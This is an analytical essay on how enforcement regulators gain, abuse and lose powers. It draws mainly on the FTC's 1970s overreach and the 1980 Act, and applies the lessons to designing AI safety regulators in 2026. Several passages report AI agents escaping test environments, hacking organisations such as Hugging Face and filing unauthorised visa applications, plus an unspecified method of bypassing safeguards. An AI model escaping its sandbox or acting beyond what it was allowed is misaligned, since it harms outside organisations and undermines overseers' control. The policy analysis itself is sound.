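# How new enforcement regulators gain powers, overreach and are restricted, and how to design AI safety regulators with that record in view

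## What the cycle is, and which AI regulators it could affect

An enforcement regulator is a public body that can investigate breaches of rules and impose penalties or orders, or ask a court to impose them. Examples include securities commissions, competition authorities and food-safety agencies, and public prosecutors do similar work under criminal law. Many of these bodies have gone through the same cycle. A legislature gives them strong powers after a public harm, they use those powers in ways that cause a new scandal, and legislators, courts or the bodies' own managers then take some of the powers back.

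Governments are now giving powers of this kind to bodies that supervise frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each law defines these companies differently, by computing power or by revenue. Governments moved faster in the second half of 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations.

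### What an enforcement body does

Suppose a company called Calder makes electric heaters, the law forbids casings hotter than 70°C, and several Calder heaters have set houses on fire. The regulator first investigates by ordering Calder to hand over its test records, interviewing the engineers, and buying heaters in shops to measure them. If the results look bad, it charges Calder by setting out in writing which rule it believes Calder broke and on what evidence, so that Calder can answer. Somebody then has to decide whether the charge is true. If it is, somebody has to choose the sanction, which might be a fine, a recall, or a ban on sales until Calder fixes the casing.

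Some agencies investigate, charge, decide and sanction by themselves, and a court reviews the result only if the company appeals. Others can investigate and charge, but must persuade a judge, who decides the case and imposes any sanction. Even an agency that needs a judge can do real damage to an innocent company, because the investigation alone may take up months of Calder's staff time and drive away some of its customers. The maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to how much power a regulator has.

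### The stages of the cycle

The cycle starts with a scandal of harm, which is public outrage at damage that regulators failed to prevent. For example, three people die in a fire, and reporters find that the regulator had two years of complaints about a company called Calder but no power to demand its test records. The legislature responds with a grant of powers, which is a law or decision that gives the regulator new authority, staff or money. Legislators often write such a law quickly and with the last disaster in mind, so they may think more about the powers than about the limits on them.

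The regulator then uses its powers widely. With new inspectors and a public that expects results, it opens cases against every heater maker in the country, including firms whose heaters never burned anything. The legislature may have wanted much of this, but more cases, run by newer staff under more pressure, also mean more chances of overreach. Overreach can mean exceeding legal limits, as when the regulator searches Calder's warehouse without the warrant that the law requires. It can also mean acting lawfully but out of proportion to the regulator's purpose, as when it shuts a factory for a month over one mislabelled box.

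The next stage is the scandal of overreach, which is public outrage at the enforcement body's own conduct, whether or not the allegations prove true. A scandal can occur without overreach, since Calder can hire publicists to stir up anger over a lawful and sensible inspection. Overreach may also cause no scandal, for example if the regulator illegally seizes a market trader's stock and the press never reports it.

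The scandal leads to a restriction, and here it matters both who restricts the regulator and how broadly. These are examples for the heater regulator:

| Who acts | Targeted restriction | General restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Requires a warrant for every factory search | Cuts the regulator's budget by a third |
| Court | Annuls Calder's fine because the regulator withheld evidence | Rules that the law set up the regulator improperly, so that none of its orders stand |
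| The regulator itself | Bans press conferences before a decision | Opens no new cases without the director's consent |

A targeted restriction limits the particular power or practice that the regulator abused. A general restriction cuts its budget, staff, independence or overall authority, so it also affects work that nobody complained about. A regulator that loses a third of its budget after a scandal over searches might close the laboratory that measures casings. The three sources of restriction also differ in how quickly they act and how long their effects last. A director can change internal rules in a week, and the next director can change them back. A court acts only when somebody sues, which can take years, but its ruling binds the regulator until a higher court overturns it or the legislature changes the law.

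Sometimes the cycle closes. A weakened or frightened regulator misses the next defect, people get hurt, and a new scandal of harm begins. This last step is far from automatic, since a regulator can lose a bad power and go on working well. (The US Federal Trade Commission, which expanded its consumer work in the 1970s and then faced curbs from Congress in 1980, is a standard case for arguing about which stages were which.)

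### The AI safety regulators of December 2026

The European Union has the AI regulator with the broadest powers. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Under the AI Act of 2024, it supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. Until August 2026 it had to rely on providers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access to it, while OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models.

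That changed on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now open formal investigations, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can also interview company staff and cut a firm off from the EU market, according to Associated Press. The Commission therefore holds all four functions, and a company that objects has to go to the EU's courts afterwards.

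The AI Office, which has 145 staff, first used its new powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One concerned the security of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a fine. If the answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

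Existing AI safety laws in the United States are state laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three enacted for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. All three centre on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for assessing and managing severe risks. *Regulating the Frontier* treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, and calls it an emerging consensus.

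California's SB 53 works differently from the European model. A developer must publish its framework, publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general, rather than that office, brings cases, and a court decides them. SB 53 does not give any of the three the power to order a model off the market. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The New York and Illinois laws are similar, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027 and also places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

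The United States has no federal AI safety regulator. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In September six companies signed a White House accord on safety, which was also voluntary. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported that the Force includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

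The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The six companies now have until 31 December to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors, but a company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). For legal enforcement, Clayton has pointed to existing laws and agencies, arguing that consumer-protection law, product-liability law and bodies such as the Department of Justice can address harms from AI (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

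General-purpose agencies have more power than "voluntary" suggests, though. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. *Reauthorized*, an AI Central newsletter that called the episode a false alarm, reports that a method of bypassing safeguards had prompted the ban, and that Anthropic had by then persuaded the department that the method also worked on rival models.

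### The break-ins as a scandal of harm

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents took part. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. More cases came out in the autumn. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that Anthropic agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website between May and August. Clayton used that incident to explain why his task force is considering mandatory incident reports.

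These harms were small. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), noted that the incidents disclosed by early November had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion. The outrage was mostly about what such agents might do next. But regulators had also plainly failed to keep up. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, told reporters in November that companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. California's reporting rules had a different gap. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* explains that SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so the requirement can easily exclude a break-in without casualties.

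California also offers the clearest evidence that the break-ins are leading to new powers. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers. On 18 September 2026 he ordered two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to require both, and how to widen incident reporting to cover loss of control over AI systems. CalMatters links the reversal to the break-ins and the public alarm around them. An Anthropic researcher had added to that alarm the same month by resigning and warning that the technology could kill everyone.

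Congress has moved in the same direction. In June, before the disclosures, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give the break-ins as a reason. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while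 their models "hack other companies' systems". Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

The incidents are not the only plausible cause of the shift in Congress between June and December. Earlier in 2026, a survey that Hendrix cites had already found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The November elections then gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Newsom's order is better evidence of the incidents' effect because it came before the elections. In Europe the incidents played no part in the grant of powers, because the AI Act had fixed the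 August date long before, but they do bear on how the AI Office uses those powers.

That use is still at an early stage. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the break-ins. In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

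Some lawyers already argue that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying the Act applies once a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. If the Commission fines a company based on that interpretation and a court rejects it, the Commission will have exceeded its legal powers, even if its purpose was sensible.

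No AI safety regulator has been through the whole cycle. The AI Office has only begun to use its powers, New York's law is not yet in force, and the federal regulator exists only in bills. The closest case to a later stage involved the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute. AI Central reported that a federal judge blocked the label, ruling that it served to punish the company rather than to protect national security. This was a targeted judicial restriction, but the Pentagon was acting as a customer, not a regulator. Evidence about how AI safety regulators fare after an overreach scandal therefore has to come from other fields.

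Efforts to restrict AI regulators have nonetheless begun. In December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Shortly before the AI Office gained its power to fine, he responded to an EU competition fine on Google by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. Neither move can have been a response to overreach by an AI safety regulator, since no such regulator had yet used its enforcement powers.

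## How to tell overreach from an organised backlash

In May 1980 the US Congress restricted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, after three years of argument about its conduct. Scholars and former officials still disagree about whether the agency stretched a vague law until Congress had to step in, or companies organised to weaken an agency that was doing its job. Both accounts are partly right. The FTC proposed rules that it could not justify, but its opponents also won relief from proceedings in which nobody had shown any abuse by the agency. They probably succeeded when they did because control of the congressional committees that oversaw the FTC had changed.

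Whoever runs or oversees an AI regulator will have to make the same judgement about complaints, usually faster and with less evidence.

### From passivity to two dozen rules

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is fairly easy to recognise, but unfairness could mean almost anything. In 1964 the agency wrote a definition while drafting a rule on cigarette warnings. It would ask whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers. The Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 1972. MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz, in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, describe the result as "seemingly unbridled authority". (MacLeod is a former FTC bureau director, and his account is broadly on the side of the agency's critics.)

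In 1969, though, the usual complaint was that the FTC did too little. The American Bar Association and associates of the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader each published a critical report that year. Critics accused the agency of chasing petty swindlers while ignoring politically connected companies. President Nixon responded by appointing a series of energetic chairmen, including Miles Kirkpatrick, who had led the bar association's study. Senior members of the agency's oversight committees also kept pressing it to regulate more, according to Walters (2022), in *Reassessing the Mythology of Magnuson-Moss*.

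The FTC then gained new powers between 1973 and 1975. It had claimed since 1962 that a loosely worded clause let it write binding rules for whole industries, and in 1973 a federal appeals court agreed in a case about octane labels on petrol pumps. Later that year Congress used a law on the Alaska oil pipeline to let the agency ask courts for injunctions. In January 1975 the Magnuson-Moss Act gave it explicit authority to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, with civil penalties for companies that broke them. The Act also required the agency to hold hearings, with some cross-examination, when making these rules.

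Rules let the FTC regulate a whole industry at once. Without a rule, the FTC had to prove that a particular used-car dealer had treated buyers unfairly or deceived them. Under a rule requiring every dealer to disclose certain facts, it would only have to show that a dealer had left them out. But such a rule also gives every dealer in the country a reason to complain to their representative in Congress.

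The agency opened sixteen rulemakings within sixteen months of the 1975 Act and four more by 1978. The subjects included funerals, used cars, hearing aids, mobile homes, vocational schools and food advertising. In 1977 President Carter made Michael Pertschuk chairman. Pertschuk had been the main architect of the 1975 Act as chief counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee. He talked publicly about going further, for example with rules to stop companies from cheating on their taxes or to make repeat polluters put an environmentalist on their boards.

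### The proposal on children's advertising

In early 1978 the FTC's staff proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at young children. For older children, they proposed banning ads only for the most sugary foods and requiring health messages to balance ads for other sugary products.

The staff argued over 346 pages that young children do not understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something, and that commercials lead them to eat more sugar, which rots their teeth. They concluded that such advertising was unfair and deceptive, whatever a particular commercial claimed. The idea had respectable support. The commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration backed action, and the American Dental Association had called for a ban on advertising sugary products on children's television.

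Nobody had shown that removing the commercials would reduce tooth decay, and the proposal might have been unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had extended free-speech protection to advertising in 1976, and appeals courts were already narrowing FTC orders that restricted more speech than necessary.

On 1 March 1978 a Washington Post editorial accepted the goal of reducing sugar but called the plan a "preposterous intervention" that would make the FTC "a great national nanny". In the lecture *Stoning the National Nanny*, Pertschuk (1981) says this hurt more than anything the industry could have published, because the Post was a liberal newspaper and it presented the agency, rather than the advertisers, as the intruder in family life. He admits he was wrong to expect that few politicians would side with "junk food" advertisers against children. He also regrets vowing that Congress would have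 "to break my arm" before he gave up the proposal.

### How Congress turned on the agency

The industries that the children's advertising proposal threatened raised money to fight it. Pertschuk cites a newspaper report of $16 million, while Walters puts the "Stop the FTC" campaign at $30 million. Tom Boggs, the lobbyist who coordinated the effort, told Pertschuk about a meeting with representatives of 32 companies and associations.

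Other businesses also complained. In autumn 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings, mostly for companies and trade associations that the FTC was investigating. The proceedings that businesses wanted Congress to stop included a monopoly case against Sunkist, a fruit growers' cooperative, and a petition to cancel the trademark "Formica" because the word had become generic. The House voted about two to one to block the funeral rule, which would have made funeral directors give customers an itemised price list.

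Pertschuk had made the lobbyists' work easier by neglecting Congress. He took nearly a year to visit the members of the House subcommittee that controlled his budget. At its hearing in March 1979, Joseph Early, a Democrat from Massachusetts, demanded to know what the FTC had ever done for the citizens of Worcester, and walked out during the answer. Pertschuk's staff then found fifteen advertisements in three days of the Worcester newspaper that reflected the agency's work. One offered Levi's at a discount, which shops could do only because the FTC had challenged the maker's price-fixing. Pertschuk sent Early the list, and a year later Early praised the agency in public. At least some members of Congress were angry because they had heard only one side.

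Congress also restricted the FTC through its funding. In late 1979 it attached a condition that barred the agency from finalising rules or starting new activities for thirty days. In May 1980 it briefly let the funding lapse, and the FTC began shutdown procedures.

By then public opinion had started to move the other way. Newspapers attacked Congress for serving lobbyists, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed committee members championing one industry after another. Carter promised to veto any bill that would "cripple the FTC". On 24 April 1980 he called the congressional negotiators to the White House and told them, issue by issue, what he would not sign. The senators gave way, and the Sunkist case and most of the funeral rule survived.

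### What the 1980 Act removed and what it left

Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. These are its main provisions:

| Sections | What the Act removed or required | What the FTC kept | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: old orders | The FTC must reconsider an order if a company shows that law or facts have changed, and decide within 120 days | The order, unless the FTC decides to change it | Permanent |
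| 3, 4, 14: company information | No publication of confidential business information; no use of certain statistical returns for enforcement | Sharing confidential information with law-enforcement bodies that agree to protect it | Permanent |
| 5: insurance | No investigations of the industry; studies only if a majority of the House or Senate commerce committee asks | Its part in a study of private insurance that supplements Medicare | Permanent |
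| 6, 13: demands for evidence | In consumer investigations, each demand must state the suspected conduct and the law involved; criminal penalties only for defying a court order | Power to demand documents, answers and testimony; ordinary subpoenas in competition cases | Permanent |
| 7: technical standards | No rules on unfair or deceptive standard-setting under the 1975 power | Possibly, rules under the older clause | Permanent |
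| 8, 9, 12, 15: rulemaking | Early notice to the public and Congress; analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives; more independent hearing officers; public records of contacts with commissioners | The power to write rules | Permanent |
| 10: paid participation | Lower limits on payments to groups that take part in rulemaking; a quarter of the money goes to regulated businesses or their representatives | The payment scheme | Limits until September 1982 |
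| 11: advertising | No rule against children's advertising as unfair; no new rulemaking against any advertising as unfair | Rules against deceptive advertising; individual cases against unfair advertising | The first permanent, the second until September 1982 |
| 16: consumer credit | Companies that relied in good faith on Federal Reserve rules have a defence | Cases against other lenders | Permanent |
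| 17: budget | Ceilings of $70 million, $75 million and $80 million for successive years | A rising authorised budget | Fiscal years 1980 to 1982 |
| 18: trademarks | No action to cancel a trademark because it has become generic | Action on other grounds | Until September 1982 |
| 19: funerals | The rule may cover only price disclosure and listed abuses such as misrepresentation, threats and forced bundles | Most of the planned rule | Until September 1982 |
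| 20: farming | No investigation of cooperatives for conduct that the law already exempts, and none of agricultural marketing orders | The Sunkist case | Until September 1982 |
| 21: veto | Both houses together can cancel an FTC rule within 90 days | The right to issue a revised rule | Until September 1982 |
| 22: oversight | Two Senate hearings a year | | Fiscal years 1980 to 1982 |

The Washington lawyers Kintner, Smith and Goldston (1980) concluded in *The Effect of the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* that the Act left the FTC's basic enforcement authority unaltered. Pertschuk, who was on the opposite side of the fight, said much the same. The agency's authorised budget even rose. The Act therefore mostly imposed targeted restrictions, though some of them targeted activities that had little to do with abuse.

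The rulemaking provisions responded to a real problem. The FTC had published broad proposals before it knew what they would cost, and Pertschuk concedes that many of the complaints about this were fair. Section 12 dealt with another defect. Kintner and colleagues explain that before the Act, outside parties could not meet the commissioners about a pending rule, but FTC staff could lobby them in private. The Act allowed outside parties to meet the commissioners and put both kinds of contact on the public record.

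The trademark clause is harder to defend. The FTC had asked another agency to cancel the Formica trademark through an ordinary legal procedure, and the owner could have won there on the merits. Section 18 stopped the FTC from bringing any such case, although the FTC had dropped the Formica petition four weeks before Carter signed the Act. The insurance clause protected an entire industry from investigation without any finding that the FTC had mistreated an insurer. Pertschuk calls such provisions "naked political sorties" by the industries concerned. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the text of the Act supports him on these two clauses.

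### The effects after 1980

The FTC itself made the most lasting change. In December 1980 it sent the leaders of its Senate subcommittee a statement that narrowed its definition of unfairness. A practice would now count as unfair only if it caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and if benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh that injury. The agency stopped considering whether a practice was immoral or unscrupulous.

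If a company adds a hidden monthly charge to its customers' phone bills, the customers lose money, get nothing for it and have little chance to notice, so the practice is unfair under the new test. A commercial for sugary cereal is a much harder case. The FTC would have to show that the commercial itself causes substantial harm, and the company could answer that parents can refuse to buy the cereal.

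The FTC treated the statement as binding precedent from 1984. In 1994 Congress wrote the test into law and barred the agency from relying mainly on public policy to find a practice unfair. The test still governs the FTC's unfairness cases, including those about AI products. MacLeod and colleagues see it as a lasting improvement that the children's proposal forced on the agency. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of FTC Unfairness Authority Conference Call with Luke Herrine* (2022), the legal scholar Luke Herrine argues instead that the FTC wrote the statement to defend what it was already doing, and that President Reagan's appointees later reinterpreted it in free-market terms. These accounts can both be true, because an agency under attack can write a limit for tactical reasons and still end up with a better rule, and its next leaders can read that rule more narrowly than its drafters meant.

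The children's proceeding ended in 1981. The staff still believed that young children could not fully understand advertising, but they had found no proof that it led to tooth decay. They also could not design a workable ban, because any version would cover some programmes that adults watched and miss others that children watched. Pertschuk implies that politics determined this result. MacLeod and colleagues accept that political pressure made the staff more careful, but point out that the evidence was missing. They seem to be right about the evidence, since nobody has produced proof from the record that advertising led to tooth decay.

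In 1982, Congress used its new veto over FTC rules to cancel a rule on used cars. A federal appeals court struck down the veto as unconstitutional, and in 1983 the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* ruled out such vetoes for all agencies. The veto, which the FTC's opponents had considered one of their main gains, lasted about two years.

Yet the FTC did retreat from writing rules. MacLeod and colleagues list eighteen major rules that it proposed between 1975 and 1978. It eventually issued six and dropped twelve, ten of which were still pending when the 1980 Act passed. Most were dropped under the leaders Reagan appointed from 1981, who subjected each proposal to economic analysis. They judged, for example, that the mobile-home rule would cost consumers twice as much as it might save them. For decades after 1984, the FTC almost never used its power to write such rules.

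Walters argues that hostile leaders, pressure from Congress and a changed political mood caused the FTC's later inactivity. The more common explanation is that the procedures in the 1975 Act made rulemaking nearly impossible, but he points out that observers described the Act as a large grant of power for a decade. The FTC also issued four of the eighteen rules after May 1980, under the tightened procedures, so the procedures alone could not have stopped it. Judging how much a scandal has weakened a regulator therefore requires looking at what the regulator stops attempting, as well as what the new law forbids.

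### Four explanations of the revolt

Ernest Gellhorn, Howard Beales and Timothy Muris blame the vague mandate. They argue that officials who can define unfairness for themselves will eventually replace consumers' choices with their own moral opinions. Gellhorn, a law professor, made this argument during the revolt, and Beales and Muris developed it later, between and after senior posts at the FTC. Muris called the children's proposal "the pinnacle of unfocused unfairness theories". If they are right, the remedy is a tighter definition of unfairness and a duty to prove injury.

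This explains why the children's proposal was so ambitious and so poorly supported. It explains the timing less well. The ban on unfair practices dates from 1938, yet the FTC was notoriously passive in the 1950s. The Supreme Court's 1972 ruling and the 1975 Act turned a vague word into a strong power. Vagueness also cannot explain the attacks on the Sunkist case, which concerned monopoly, or on the funeral rule, whose final version required little more than honesty and a price list.

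Pertschuk and Herrine attribute the backlash mainly to organised business. Herrine calls the standard account a "winner's history", told by people who took over the agency after criticising it. He says that polls and most public comments favoured the proposal on children's advertising. He also says that companies which used to compete for regulatory favours had learned during the 1970s to lobby together. In 1978 they defeated a bill to create a new consumer protection agency, and they then targeted the FTC.

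The range of businesses' demands fits an organised backlash well. They asked Congress to stop new regulation, but also to stop the FTC's efforts to remove restrictions, such as the limits that professional associations placed on their members' advertising. Businesses that opposed overregulation on principle would have welcomed those efforts. But businesses did not always act together. The lobbyists against the proposal on children's advertising worked to defeat the funeral directors' amendment because they feared it would prevent the whole bill from passing.

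Herrine suggests, less convincingly, that the Washington Post's dependence on advertising revenue helps to explain its editorial. That may be true, but Pertschuk names the Post among the papers that later attacked Congress for trying to cripple the FTC. An editor who thought the FTC had gone too far in one case, and that Congress had gone too far in many, would have written both pieces.

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran offered a third explanation in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983). They compared the kinds of case the FTC brought from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s with the political views of the senators on its oversight subcommittee, as rated by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. The mix of cases shifted as the senators' ratings and the agency's budget changed. They concluded that the FTC had never been out of control. It had been active when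 the subcommittee wanted it to be, and Congress punished it after the members who wanted that activity had left.

Pertschuk's account supports much of this theory. He writes that deaths, retirements and elections had broken up the consumer-minded majority on the Senate Commerce Committee, and that he did not fully grasp this when he took office. But the FTC launched its boldest proposal in 1978, when an agency that simply followed its committee would have grown cautious. Congress had strong influence, but it worked with a delay, during which an inattentive chairman could pursue proposals that Congress no longer supported. The political scientist Terry Moe also objected that the statistics left out presidents and the agency's own leaders. Nixon's appointments, for example, could have made the FTC more active even if the subcommittee had stayed the same.

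Three further theories describe the cycle as something like a natural process. Marver Bernstein, in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), argued that regulatory commissions have a life cycle, with a vigorous youth, a cautious maturity, and an old age in which they mostly protect the industry. The FTC of the 1960s fits the last stage, but it became aggressive in its sixth decade, so age is a poor predictor. Anthony Downs proposed an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would take, and loses interest. The jurist John Coffee later described a "regulatory sine curve" in finance. Regulation tightens after a crisis, while ordinary investors are angry, and loosens once they stop paying attention, because the industry is still paying attention.

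Between 1970 and 1979, the consumer movement lost energy and the industry's lobbying grew. Downs and Coffee account for this change, but the vague-mandate theory does not. But public attention does not follow a fixed course. It returned in early 1980, this time to the lobbying, in time to save the funeral rule. Pertschuk noticed that older people wrote to Congress about funerals in particular, because they understood the rule and expected to need it. A regulator may be able to influence whether people are still paying attention when a backlash comes, for instance by taking on cases whose benefits they can see.

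### Questions to ask about a new scandal

*Did the regulator break a legal limit?* The children's proposal broke none, because it never became a rule. A federal judge disqualified Pertschuk from the proceeding in 1978 for having prejudged it, but an appeals court reversed that decision the following year. The FTC's 1978 rule on vocational schools is a clearer example of illegality. A court struck it down in 1979 because the agency had not defined the forbidden practices specifically enough. When a regulator has broken the law, a court can often fix the problem without new legislation. But if the regulator acted lawfully and out of proportion, somebody has to weigh the benefits of its action against the costs instead of relying on a shocking anecdote.

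One test is who raised the complaint. Most of the FTC's accusers were companies under investigation. Regulated companies often know more than anyone else about what a rule will cost, so they may be right, but their complaints need confirmation from somebody with nothing to gain. The Washington Post's editorial carried weight for this reason, as did Pertschuk's own admission that many proposals had been too broad. It also helps to check whether the complaints have a common theme. Objections to vague proposals and private meetings point to a fault in the regulator, whereas a list of unrelated grievances about cereal, trademarks and oranges mostly reflects which industries had lobbyists.

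*Did an independent review confirm the complaint?* The Senate hearings of 1979 gave industry witnesses most of the time and let the agency reply at the end, so they were not an independent review. The courts reviewed some of the FTC's rules and orders, with mixed results. The FTC staff's 1981 report examined the evidence on children's advertising thoroughly, but the staff worked for an agency that had nearly lost its funding. Legislators who act before any review may have to rely on accounts that are later discredited, as happened with much of the testimony against the Internal Revenue Service in the late 1990s.

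One way to tell whether a restriction matches the abuse is to ask what it would have prevented. If the law had required a cost-benefit analysis in 1978, the staff would have had to face the gap in their evidence on tooth decay before they published the proposal. The trademark clause would have prevented only the Formica petition.

*Had political control changed first?* This is easy to check but often overlooked. When the committees, the president or the agency's leaders change, conduct that the old overseers encouraged can become a scandal even if it has not got worse. Political control over the FTC had clearly changed first. That explains why Congress attacked the agency's strong proposals along with its weak ones, though it does not excuse the weak ones.

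The answers can conflict, and then the sensible response is to accept some of the proposed restrictions and reject others. Carter did roughly this in 1980 when he accepted the new procedures but threatened a veto over the attacks on particular cases, although he let the insurance and trademark clauses through.

Suppose that in 2027 the European Commission fines OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company and the US government accuse the Commission of overreach. It would be unclear whether the fine was lawful, because whether the AI Act covers testing is disputed. The accusation would be weak evidence about the AI Office's conduct, since the company would have to pay the fine and the US president had already attacked the EU for fining Google. The EU's courts could review the fine independently, though perhaps not for years. If they ruled against the Commission, amending the Act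 to specify when it applies to testing would be a proportionate response. Removing the AI Office's power to demand information would go too far, because that power is useful whichever way the courts rule.

The Pentagon's supply-chain label on Anthropic is a simpler case. The complaint again came from the affected company, but a judge upheld it and blocked only the label.

Anyone setting up a federal AI regulator in the United States should keep the last question in mind from the start. If the new Democratic majority in Congress creates a strong regulator in 2027 and later loses control of its committees, the regulator may find, as Pertschuk did, that it is following instructions from people who have left.

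### Why restricted agencies cannot show how common the cycle is

The FTC appears in histories of overreach because Congress restricted it. Its case can help us study how a backlash works, but not estimate how often one happens. Suppose forty regulators gain strong powers after public harms, and legislatures later restrict ten of them. A historian who studies only those ten will find the full cycle every time and may conclude that it is nearly inevitable, although the true rate is one in four.

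The same selection can mislead people about causes. If industry lobbied hard against all forty agencies, lobbying cannot explain why only ten were restricted. But if the historian looks only at those ten, he or she might conclude that lobbying leads to restriction. To find out why those ten were restricted, the historian also has to look at the agencies that kept their powers. The European Commission, for example, kept its merger control powers even after courts had annulled several of its decisions.

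MacLeod and colleagues compare the children's proposal with two other FTC rules that threatened whole industries. In 1964 the agency ordered warnings on cigarette packets and advertisements. Congress stopped the rule from taking effect, but then required a milder warning itself. In 2003 the agency created the Do Not Call registry, which lets people block most sales calls. The registry proposal drew more than 64,000 comments and strong opposition from business, and a trial judge ruled that the registry violated free speech. But Congress supported the registry, and an appeals court upheld it in 2004.

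The same agency therefore faced angry industries three times but suffered a serious loss of power only once. The registry differed from the children's proposal in at least two ways that might matter: Congress had asked for it, and each person could decide whether to join. Three rules are too few to say which difference mattered more. A better estimate would follow every regulator that gained major powers in a given period, including those rarely written about, for the same number of years. Without such a count, histories of restricted agencies can show how an AI regulator might lose its powers, but not how likely that is.

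## Setting the mandate and the powers to investigate

The FTC got into trouble partly because it could interpret "unfair" to mean almost anything. A tighter definition helps, but legislators also have to decide how much suspicion officials need before they open an inquiry, what they can demand, who must approve the demand, and who may see the results. Parliament had defined British councils' surveillance powers fairly narrowly, for example, but one council still used them to follow a mother driving her children to school.

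### The Poole school case

The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) made covert surveillance lawful if a designated official believed it was necessary for a listed purpose and proportionate to that purpose. Councils could use such surveillance only to prevent or detect crime or prevent disorder, and the official could be one of the council's own managers.

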